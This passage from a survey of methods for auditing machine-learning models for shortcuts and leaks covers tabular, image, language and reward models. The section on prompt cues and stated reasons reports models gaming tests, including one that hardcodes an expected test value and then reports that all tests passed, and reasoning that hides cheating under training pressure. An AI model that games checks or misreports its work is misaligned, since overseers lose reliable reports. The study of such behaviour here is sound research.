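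If the data record the suspect feature, comparing subgroups gives a more specific answer. DeGrave notes that researchers used this method to discover that models for collapsed lungs relied on chest drains. The comparison can also reveal failures that an average can hide. A skin-lesion classifier in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, by Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), had an average accuracy of 82% across groups but 52% in the worst one.

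### Properties that are not input columns

An image model has no input column for properties such as the hospital or the date, so an auditor cannot change or remove them directly. The auditor can instead record one of these properties for each test image and check whether the model's output varies with it among images with the same true label. This tests whether the property and the output are independent given the label.

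Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, applied this to networks that judge from drone photographs whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. They compared three models:

- a base model trained on the photographs, with an accuracy of 72%
- an adjusted version, with an accuracy of 88%, which reversed the base model's answers where its attribution maps suggested that they were unreliable
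- a network trained only on everyday photographs, as a control

The study tested eight properties on 194 images, using three statistical tests of independence. The outputs of both cauliflower models varied with the diameter of the head, which farmers go by, even though leaves often hide it. They did not vary detectably with the plant's position in the field or the amount of weed around the plant. The base model's output also varied with the recording date, but the adjusted model's did not vary significantly with it. The control used none of the eight properties, so the other two models must have learned to use them from the cauliflower photographs.

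The date could easily become a shortcut, because plants photographed later in the season are more often ready. The adjusted model may still use it, since its scores rose slightly with the date and a test on 194 images can miss a weak effect. Its output also varied with the image's average brightness, which is related to the date because the weather differed between the four recording days. Among plants that were not ready, both models gave higher scores to brighter images, though the trend was weaker in the adjusted one.

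Head size could also explain the finding about the base model. "Not ready" covers both small and nearly ripe heads, and heads grow between recording dates. A model that used only head size could therefore give higher scores on later dates, even among plants with the same label. Testing the date among plants of similar head size would separate the two explanations. The choice of test also matters because no test of this kind is reliable for every possible distribution, as Penzel and colleagues acknowledge.

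In the two-hospital example, this method detects the proxy that retraining missed. When the hospital column is deleted but the ward code is left in, the average predicted risk for well patients is 20% at hospital A and 5% at hospital B. For a model that uses only the shadow, the average is 12% at both hospitals.

### Generated images that move the prediction

The cauliflower researchers had to choose the eight properties in advance. In their audit of the five melanoma classifiers, DeGrave and colleagues let physicians name the properties. Two were consumer smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one was modeled on the winner of a public competition.

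For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to redraw a photograph in two versions, one that the classifier would label benign and one it would label malignant. The training rewarded versions that looked realistic, stayed close to the original and differed only in ways that moved the prediction in the intended direction. Comparing the two versions with each other, instead of with the original, guards against mistaking a quirk of the generator for something the classifier uses.

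Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of such images without knowing which version was which. They said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and described, in their own words, every difference they noticed. For every classifier, the most common difference was darker pigment in the spot itself. Darker pigment usually made the prediction more malignant, as it would for a dermatologist, except when the researchers gave a classifier trained on ordinary photographs images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

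Other differences lay outside the spot, including hair, skin texture, nearby brown spots and a pinker tint in the surrounding skin. The tint often covered the whole image, which suggested that it came from lighting or camera settings. The same property could push one classifier towards "benign" and another towards "malignant", which is hard to explain if the property is a real medical sign.

The researchers could also change the tint directly, so they shifted the colours of 20,260 images and recorded each classifier's output. Pinker images looked more benign to an academic classifier called DeepDerm and more malignant to an app called Scanoma, as the generated images had suggested. This is strong evidence that tint affects the classifiers' output, because it comes from a separate test on real photographs. The findings about hair and skin texture rest on the generated images alone, because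 the researchers had no reliable way to edit those properties separately.

How often the dermatologists noticed a difference does not show how much it affects the classifier's output. They noted a pinker background most often for the competition-style model, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift affected DeepDerm's output most. The generated images can also mix properties that have different causes. Darker surrounding skin made all five classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, but the images could not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to dim lighting.

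Finding no shortcut in generated images is weaker evidence than finding one. In *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) generated versions of chest X-rays that a model would classify as abnormal. The changes were concentrated in the chest, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned no shortcut from the scanner or the background. But their system redraws each X-ray from only 100 numbers, so it may be unable to reproduce a small mark that the model uses. A shortcut such as a chest drain would also lie inside the area they considered safe.

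Testing the generated image changes on other models can provide a partial check. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026), three separate classifiers of tumour images also changed their predictions in the intended direction, which suggests that the generated changes were not just quirks of one model. This agreement does not rule out a shortcut, because classifiers trained on the same collection can all learn the same one.

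### From results to a verdict

Together, the tests and the provenance check separate five explanations for a flag:

| Verdict | Available when the model is used? | Does changing it move the output? | Associated with the target by itself? | Will the relationship hold in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | No, or not in the same form | Yes | Usually | No |
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suppressor | Yes | Yes | No | Only while it still tracks the noise |
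| Legitimate predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False alarm | Either | No | Either | Does not matter |

A "no" in the third column is valid only if the auditor also changed the feature's duplicates. Interactions and fitted noise can produce the same pattern as a suppressor, so distinguishing among the three takes further tests.

Shortcuts and legitimate predictors differ only in the last column. In the two-hospital example, staff know the hospital when a patient arrives, so the hospital variable is not a leak. It is associated with illness, and changing it moves the predicted risk by 17 points on average. It is a shortcut if the developers plan to sell the model to a third hospital, but a legitimate predictor if they will use the model only at A and B to produce a single ranking and the illness rates stay the same. The test results are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs a written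 description of the intended use before giving a verdict.

### Repair

The obvious way to fix a leak or a shortcut is to drop the feature and its proxies, then retrain. This will probably lower the score on the original test data. For example, the restricted model of Tanaka and colleagues did worse than the full one on the original optimisation problems but better on the stretched ones.

Editing the model directly avoids retraining. An expert could do this with the asthma term in the pneumonia model, but not with a neural network, which has no separate term for each feature.

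For image networks, developers can penalise reliance during training. Someone first marks the irrelevant part of each image, such as the background. A method called "right for the right reasons" (RRR) then minimises

prediction error + λ × (size of the gradient over the marked pixels)² + β × (size of the network's weights)²

The middle term discourages the network from reacting to small changes in the marked pixels, and λ sets how strongly. But a gradient that is small at one image can become large after a slight change to those pixels. Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient within a range of such changes. One version of their method, Rand-R4, estimates this maximum by trying random changes, and another, Cert-R4, calculates an upper bound on it.

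Their results for two real datasets, one of skin lesions and one of plants, were:

| Training | Skin lesions: average accuracy | Skin lesions: worst group | Plants: average accuracy | Plants: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 51.7% | 70.8% | 52.5% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 63.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| Rand-R4 | 87.3% | 78.2% | 67.2% | 66.5% |
| Cert-R4 | 85.4% | 71.5% | 82.7% | 82.3% |

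RRR raised worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions but lowered average accuracy by almost ten points. Both newer versions raised both measures on that dataset. On the plants, Rand-R4's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs, so Cert-R4 looks like the safer choice there.

Marking every training image would take a lot of work, but Ghitu and colleagues report that marking 20% of them can be enough. The penalty covers only the marked pixels, so the network can still learn the same clue if it also appears elsewhere in the image. The repaired model therefore needs the same tests as the original.

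## Language models: auditing features that are not columns

Text has no columns for an expert to mark as irrelevant. The irrelevant variable may be a single word, a property of the whole text such as its length, or a concept a network represents internally, such as the gender of the person described. An auditor can still rank such features and change them one at a time, but must first decide what counts as a feature and how to change it without changing what the text means.

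### Importance scores for words

Scores for words work much like scores for pixels. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and the gradient has a separate value for each number. The auditor has to combine these values into one score, and the score depends on the method. If a word had only two gradient values, 3 and −3, their average would be 0, but their length as a vector (the square root of the sum of their squares) would be about 4.2.

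Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared methods by planting a shortcut and checking whether each method found it:

1. Insert nonsense words into copies of some real texts, and label those copies by a rule that uses only the nonsense words.
2. Train a model on the original texts plus the altered ones.
3. Confirm that this model gets almost every new altered text right, while a model trained on the original texts alone gets only half of them right.
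4. Rank the words in each altered text by importance, and count how many of the top places go to planted words.

In one test, the order of the words "zeroa" and "onea" determined whether a film review counted as positive or negative. The table gives the share of the top two places that went to these words, for BERT (a language model from 2018) and for an LSTM (an older type of network). For Integrated Gradients and LIME, which have several settings, the figures are for settings that did comparatively well.

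| Score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × the word's own numbers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, recommend using the gradient's length to check BERT classifiers. The LSTM column shows that this advice does not carry over to other networks, so an auditor should repeat the planting test on the type of model being audited.

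The planted words predicted the label perfectly, which is rare for a real shortcut. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a subtler shortcut in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model, to classify film reviews, and made one actor's name appear only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names were in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Putting the "negative" actor in positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor in negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

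LIME and a new method that examines attention heads both separated the planted names from random names better than Integrated Gradients did. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information between words, and a few of them pushed the output towards a label as soon as they detected the actor's name. Switching these heads off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6 and barely changed the results on reviews with their original names. The remaining loss was less than 1 point for the "negative" actor but 11 points for the "positive" actor.

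*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 scores on newer models, including Qwen3, with words that occur naturally. The task was to detect hate speech, and the suspect words named a race, gender or religion. The researchers swapped each such word for one naming another group and measured how much the predicted probability changed. Scores based on removing a word or on the gradient's length were among the best at picking out the texts where the swap mattered most. Scores that averaged the gradient again did much worse.

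The same scores could not reliably identify the fairest of several models. Swapping the words in a few hundred texts worked better and usually took less computing. So the swap is the better test when an auditor already has a list of suspect words, and importance scores are more useful for finding words to add to it.

An expert still has to judge those words. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to automate part of this by comparing rankings across datasets. "Spielberg" may matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews, whereas "good" matters in both. The comparison also flags "delicious", which is a legitimate reason to call a restaurant review positive. The researchers therefore replaced each flagged word with near-synonyms, reasoning that a prediction based on meaning should stay the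 same.

### Patterns that span a whole text

Some patterns in text, such as a sentence's length or its overlap with another sentence, can't be identified from any single word. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, turn such patterns into features by having a language model write each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They keep the patterns associated with a label in each of two separate samples. Another language model then edits texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure how the classifier's output changes.

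They applied this to a standard task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns in the data, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a related model trained more thoroughly, relied on six. The combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other raised the odds of its label tenfold. A ranking based on the data alone would have put this pattern near the top, but neither model relied on it.

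Ravuru and Srivastava also tested words such as those expressing praise or criticism in film reviews, and found that BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns they could test. They take this as confirmation that the method does not flag legitimate features. A simpler explanation is that the edits kept the meaning, so other words presumably conveyed the same opinion. The test measures reliance on a particular wording, so a result of zero does not mean that the model ignores that opinion.

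The edits are fairly accurate. The researchers checked 100 of them, and 94 left the correct label unchanged. But an edit often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of any one of them.

### Cues in a prompt and the reasons a model gives

An auditor can test a model that writes answers by comparing its answers to two prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. The model's written reasoning is a second source of evidence, because it may mention the detail. Turpin and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that this reasoning can be misleading. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes the typical case, in which adding "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C" pushes a model towards C, whether or not C is correct, and the model then justifies C on other grounds.

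An auditor needs to measure how often the cue changes the answer and, when it does, how often the reasoning mentions the cue. In an invented example, an auditor asks 1,000 questions with and without the professor, and 120 answers switch to the suggested option. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditor also repeats the original prompts and finds that 20 answers switch to that option anyway. The cue is therefore responsible for about 100 switches. If the reasoning mentions the professor in 30 of them, the disclosure rate is about 30%.

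Recent studies of larger tasks report very different rates of disclosure. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined what AI agents wrote in the 681 runs where they exploited one. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks with a test they could pass only by breaking the specification. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning.

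| Model or study | Shortcuts taken | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in BAITBENCH | 681 | 59% (identified the shortcut or questioned its validity) |
| Kimi K3, programming tasks | 83 | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, programming tasks | 120 | 0% |
| Google's run, at the start | Not given | 89% |
| Google's run, at the end | Not given | 64% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because some concern the reasoning and others the agent's report to its user, but the two programming results come from the same tasks. Kimi K3 usually explained the contradiction and asked for the test to be corrected. Gemini 3.6 Flash would, for example, add a line that returned the expected value for the exact case in the test, then report that all tests had passed. Asking the models in advance what they would do would not have helped predict this behavior, since in 200 hypothetical dilemmas Kimi K3 never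 chose a shortcut and Gemini 3.6 Flash chose one only once or twice.

In Google's run, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

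Ordinary training can have a similar result. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a small model trained to pass visible programming tests often just stored the expected answers in a table, while its reasoning contained only generic remarks about debugging. Changes to the training made the table appear in the reasoning more often, but the model still used the table.

A model's stated reasons cannot serve as a feature ranking, because they leave out features that changed the answer and don't measure how much each feature mattered. The rate of omission also varies too much between models for an auditor to correct for it. A stated reason is still a useful lead, which the auditor can test with a pair of prompts.

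Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues left out reasoning models because importance scores went mainly to the models' own reasoning rather than the input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing importance back through the generated text to the prompt. In tests that perturbed the input in order of importance, the method beat direct scoring in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. The comparisons did not involve planted shortcuts, so they do not measure how often the method would catch one.

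### Concepts inside the network

A model may use a concept, such as gender, that a text conveys through many different words. To find it, researchers look at the network's internal state, a long vector h that represents the text at a given layer. A single number in h rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder rewrites h in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

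a = max(0, W·h + b)

ĥ = D·a + c

Each entry of a is the strength of one feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the entries of a)

The first part keeps the reconstruction accurate and the second pushes most features to zero. People then read the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents.

Marks and colleagues used these features for an expert audit in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Their method, SHIFT, works as follows:

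1. Train a classifier that uses the language model's internal state.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's output, and keep those that matter most.
3. Have a person inspect each of these features and mark the ones that are irrelevant to the task.
4. Set the marked features to zero whenever the classifier runs.

The standard test trains a classifier to identify a person's profession from a short biography, using data in which profession and gender are correlated. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that uses a feature for feminine pronouns to tell doctors from nurses. A person who sees that feature among the classifier's features can switch it off without knowing beforehand that gender was the problem.

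*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that, after SHIFT, the classifier got the profession right in 88.5% of cases on test data where gender and profession are unrelated. A classifier that used only gender would be right in 50%. For the worst combination of gender and profession, accuracy was 76.0%. The classifier's answers matched the person's gender in 54.0% of cases, close to the 50% expected if it ignored gender.

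Most later evaluations don't rely on a person to choose the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* chose which features to switch off in its own version by their measured effect on gender predictions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) took the 50 features most involved in the spurious signal and had a language model filter them. Scores before and after filtering correlated at 0.81, so the filter changed the comparison between autoencoders little. Both procedures require the auditor to know what the spurious signal is, so they test whether the autoencoder isolates gender, but not whether an expert would have noticed it.

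The list that the expert reads may also be poorly ordered. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 autoencoder features with SHAP, then artificially changed each feature and measured the effect on the output. The correlation between a feature's SHAP importance and the size of its effect was only 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. The linear classifier's own weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

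The autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ also never equals h exactly. Information missing from ĥ has no feature, so no one can inspect it or switch it off. *Decoding Dark Matter* reduced this gap by training autoencoders on a specialised subject, which recovered rarer concepts. An auditor can test for any remaining gender information by checking whether the output still varies with gender after the edit, as they would after deleting a column.

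### Reward models that favour length and flattery

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person. It learns from pairs of answers and people's preferences between them, usually with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. If an answer gains 0.5 points just for being longer, the reward model gives it a 62% chance of being preferred to an equally good short one. A language model trained to raise its score can then learn to write longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that this training greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the original data.

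*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several suspect properties of an answer: its length in characters, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, and the share of its words that also appear in the question. An auditor can plot the score against each one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots it against length for mathematical answers. Such a plot cannot establish a shortcut by itself, because a longer answer may also be better.

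Planting a phrase avoids this problem. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers in the training data but not in every test. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 0.47 in the worst case, about the same as the 0.49 for random scoring. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* also planted a flattering opening in its training data, which lowered an ordinary reward model's performance by 11.4 points on familiar kinds of question and 5.8 on new ones. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) similarly tests models on answers that are flattering but wrong.

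These experiments show what a reward model can learn from contaminated data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested what five existing reward models had learned by adding a user's suggestion to questions where the model had originally given the correct answer its highest score. Using only these questions makes the result easier to interpret, since a model that doesn't know the answer could reasonably defer to the user. All five models showed a statistically significant bias towards answers that agreed with the user, though the bias was much smaller in the four newer models than in the older one.

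A reward model can also be readable, like the pneumonia model with one graph per feature. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores answers on a list of named behaviours and fits a weight to each, using preferences from Gemma, a language model that followed a written constitution for AI behaviour. The constitution discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. This is the same kind of flag as asthma lowering the predicted risk of death, because the feature matters but its effect is in the wrong direction.

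A wrong sign in a model with many correlated features could come from suppression, so it needs a second test. The second test compared ratings of the same text when the user claimed to like it and when they claimed to dislike it. The ratings differed, and a larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference.

Removing one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated spurious features, correcting for length shifts training pressure to the others, most likely sycophancy and a confident tone. It also cites two length corrections that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted a longer answer. Auditors should therefore measure all the suspect features again after each repair, and include some questions where a longer answer is appropriate.

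Ravuru and Srivastava searched for surface patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. Length and formatting were the strongest patterns in one group of questions, and headings mattered in another. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals almost perfectly separated preferred from rejected answers, with an odds ratio of 161. But refusing is often the correct response to a dangerous request, so this pattern may be legitimate. The search also didn't test any reward models, so it found shortcuts that a model could use but didn't show that any model uses them.

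### Can a language model stand in for the expert?

Language models encode some knowledge of most subjects and can rate thousands of features in the time a clinician takes to rate a few. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models only feature names and a task description, and asked, for example, how important blood pressure is for predicting heart failure. The best models picked features about as well as the LASSO, a standard statistical method that uses the data.

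Much of this ability depends on the column names. *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (2026) compared language models with statistical methods on 18 datasets. Meaningful names substantially improved a small Qwen model's feature choices when the target was a quantity, but had a smaller and less consistent effect when it was a category. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) also found that real names improve a language model's numerical predictions. A language model would therefore be of little help in judging a column called "var_17", and a misleading name could make its judgment worse.

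These studies judge the choices by how well they predict, which is the wrong standard for an audit. By that standard, choosing the use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure would count as a success.

Direct comparisons with specialists are harder to find. In the study of employment tribunals, DeepSeek agreed with each of the two legal experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. But with only 30 phrases, each rate of agreement has a standard error of 8 or 9 percentage points, so the study does not establish how much worse DeepSeek is than a second expert. The experts also disagreed with each other often enough that an auditor should not treat any one specialist's judgments as the correct answers.

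Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues asked language models whether particular predictions relied on bias, and the models did poorly. The researchers compared the models' answers with how many percentage points each prediction changed when they swapped the words indicating race.

| Method | Predictions flagged, of 4,000 | Average movement if flagged | Average movement if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own predictions | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
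| GPT-OSS-120B | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Top half by gradient length | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

The predictions that Qwen3-4B flagged were less sensitive to race than the rest. The larger model did better but still missed most of the sensitive predictions. Identifying sensitive predictions is harder than judging whether race should matter, because it requires knowing what another network computed, which an auditor can measure directly.

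A language model is more useful for suggesting what to test than for judging whether a feature is harmless. A bad suggestion wastes some computing time, whereas wrongly judging a feature harmless could end the audit. In *UNMASK*, a language model proposed several known shortcuts, such as word overlap and negation, after seeing only unlabelled examples. The statistical tests and edits then filtered its suggestions.

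An auditor who wants a language model's ratings can collect them blind, with the same form that the experts fill in. Twenty answers from one model should not count as twenty raters, since they come from the same training and probably share the same mistakes. As a check, the auditor can also include some features whose status is already known, such as a code that staff enter only after the outcome. If the language model approves that code, its approval of the other features is weak evidence.

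## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

The tests in the previous sections mostly start with a suspect feature that the auditor can change, shuffle or remove. Often the auditor has no suspect feature, and the expert has to notice the shortcut in a ranking or a set of attribution maps. This can fail even if the expert would recognise the shortcut on sight.

A feature ranking covers only the features that someone listed. If a table has no column for the hospital, the hospital can't appear in an ordinary ranking, even if the model infers it from other columns. An attribution map covers every pixel, but it can highlight a hospital tag only if the image contains one. If 1% of the images have a tag and the auditor inspects 50 maps at random, the chance that at least one includes a tag is about 40%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 maps. If the auditor's images come from a hospital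 that doesn't use tags, none of the maps will show one, however many the auditor inspects.

### Models with planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues tested how well explanations reveal a shortcut when the auditor does not know what to look for. They used three image tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying ten breeds of dog. For each task, they used the spurious score to separate normal models from faulty ones, which relied on a planted hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

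They measured how alike two attribution maps look with an index called structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

- For a known signal, they compared the faulty model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
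- For an unknown signal, they compared the faulty and normal models' maps of an image without the signal. A high score means that an auditor who has only such images will see nothing unusual.
- For false alarms, they compared the faulty and normal models' maps of an image with the signal. A high score means that the normal model looks as suspicious as the faulty one.

These scores are for the hand X-rays, with two of the four methods tested. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network.

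| Comparison | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps picked out the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but not the blur. A blurred background has no edges or bright patches to highlight, and an expert who saw a map of it would have trouble telling it from an ordinary background.

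Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal, but the scores clearly support this only for Guided Backpropagation. With the other three methods, the unknown-signal scores for the tag were between 0.32 and 0.42. That is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so the faulty model's maps looked different from the normal model's. However, an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and two normal models trained from different starting points would probably also produce somewhat different maps.

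The evidence on false alarms is stronger. In the dog task, gradient maps scored 0.71 against the ideal map for faulty models and 0.76 for normal models, which ignored the tag. An auditor looking for maps that highlight the tag would therefore have suspected the wrong models, much as in the 2026 watermark experiment.

### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not use maps. One, called TCAV, measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that share the concept, such as hand X-rays with a tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images using the network's internal state h. The classifier's weights give a direction v that represents the concept. The sensitivity of a class to the concept is then

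sensitivity = (gradient of the class score with respect to h) · v

A positive value means the class score rises as the internal state moves towards the concept. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the bones and joints that doctors inspect to judge bone age, and the researchers tested these as concepts alongside the planted signals.

TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not reliance on the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the maps. But the scores for the bones and joints did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models, so an auditor who tested only medically sensible concepts would have had no warning. As with a feature ranking, someone has to put the shortcut on the list before TCAV can detect it.

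The other kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, meaning how much the loss on a test image would change if each training image were given more weight. The auditor may spot the pattern if the top-ranked training images all have a tag, but only after choosing a test image that has one too.

A common check on such rankings is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class. This share rose when the model relied on a planted signal, so the check made faulty models look better. Adebayo and colleagues warn that it can give false confidence.

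### A study with 200 users

To find out what people would do with these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants to judge models that identify dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the models might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, as a control. These were the median ratings:

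| Explanation | Normal model, users not told | Normal model, users told | Faulty model, users not told | Faulty model, users told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Users who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any method. Users who had been warned rejected them only when they saw concept scores, where the signal appeared by name.

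The explanations had some effect on unwarned users. Those who saw maps or concept scores gave faulty models a median rating one point lower than normal ones, whereas those who saw only predictions rated both at 4. A rating of 3 suggests doubt, which might be enough to prompt further tests in a real audit. Users who saw influential training images gave every model a median rating of 3, so they may just have been unsure what to make of the explanation.

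The study provides little evidence about specialists. Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Participants judged dog pictures, so the study did not test whether a radiologist would object to a map that highlights a tag on an X-ray. All the experiments used images, and a table with a column called "hospital" may be easier to judge.

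### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown shortcut, but in a form people miss. They tested this by replacing the human user with a trained detector:

1. Train 100 faulty models, which rely on a planted signal, and 100 normal ones.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of model each explanation came from.
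3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The pictures were simple computer-generated shapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise. In the hardest test, the picture did not contain the signal and belonged to a class not linked to it. The table gives the range of scores across the three signals.

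| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (Integrated Gradients) | 0.59–0.69 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.71–0.86 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.58–0.65 | 0.56–0.64 |

All of these are better than guessing. For the three-dimensional shapes, the detector could identify a faulty model almost perfectly from a single map of an unrelated picture, although a person could see no obvious sign of the fault in the maps. Learning a shortcut for one class apparently changes how the network processes the others.

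Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the structural similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. Maps they made of pure random noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, compared with 1 for perfect maps. The scores barely distinguished useless explanations from ideal ones in this test, which is a reason to give the user study more weight than the scores in the 2022 paper.

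The reply shows that the information exists, but it does not solve the auditor's problem. The detector learned from 140 models that the researchers had labelled as faulty or normal, and all the faulty ones relied on the same signal it later had to detect. Anyone who can build that training set already knows the shortcut and could test for it directly by editing an image. A more relevant experiment would train the detector on models that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on models that rely on noise. If it still worked, an auditor could use it without having a particular shortcut in mind, although shortcuts in real photographs might be harder to detect than simple shapes.

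### Data scientists reading importance plots

Tabular data avoids some of these difficulties because every feature has a name. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Six worked with an additive model that, like the pneumonia model, has one graph per feature, and five used SHAP plots for boosted trees.

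The researchers had planted a leak by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values. The predicted chance of a high income therefore jumped at 38. They asked each participant about the relationship between age and income, and counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success. Only 4 of the 11 succeeded. One participant who saw the jump commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

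Three participants noticed that two columns both recorded education, which splits education's importance between them. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. On average, participants found 2.5 of six issues, even though each question pointed them to the right place. They would probably have found fewer in an unprompted audit.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half the participants, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared at the top of the ranking and the most important at the bottom. This is close to a direct test of whether people notice a nonsensical ranking on a subject most adults know something about.

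Participants who saw the scrambled names had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion, and they did not rate the model significantly less ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of participants gave a favourable rating. Many did not understand what they were shown, and only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis in the overall ranking. More experienced participants were more sceptical, which is some reason to expect better results from a trained auditor.

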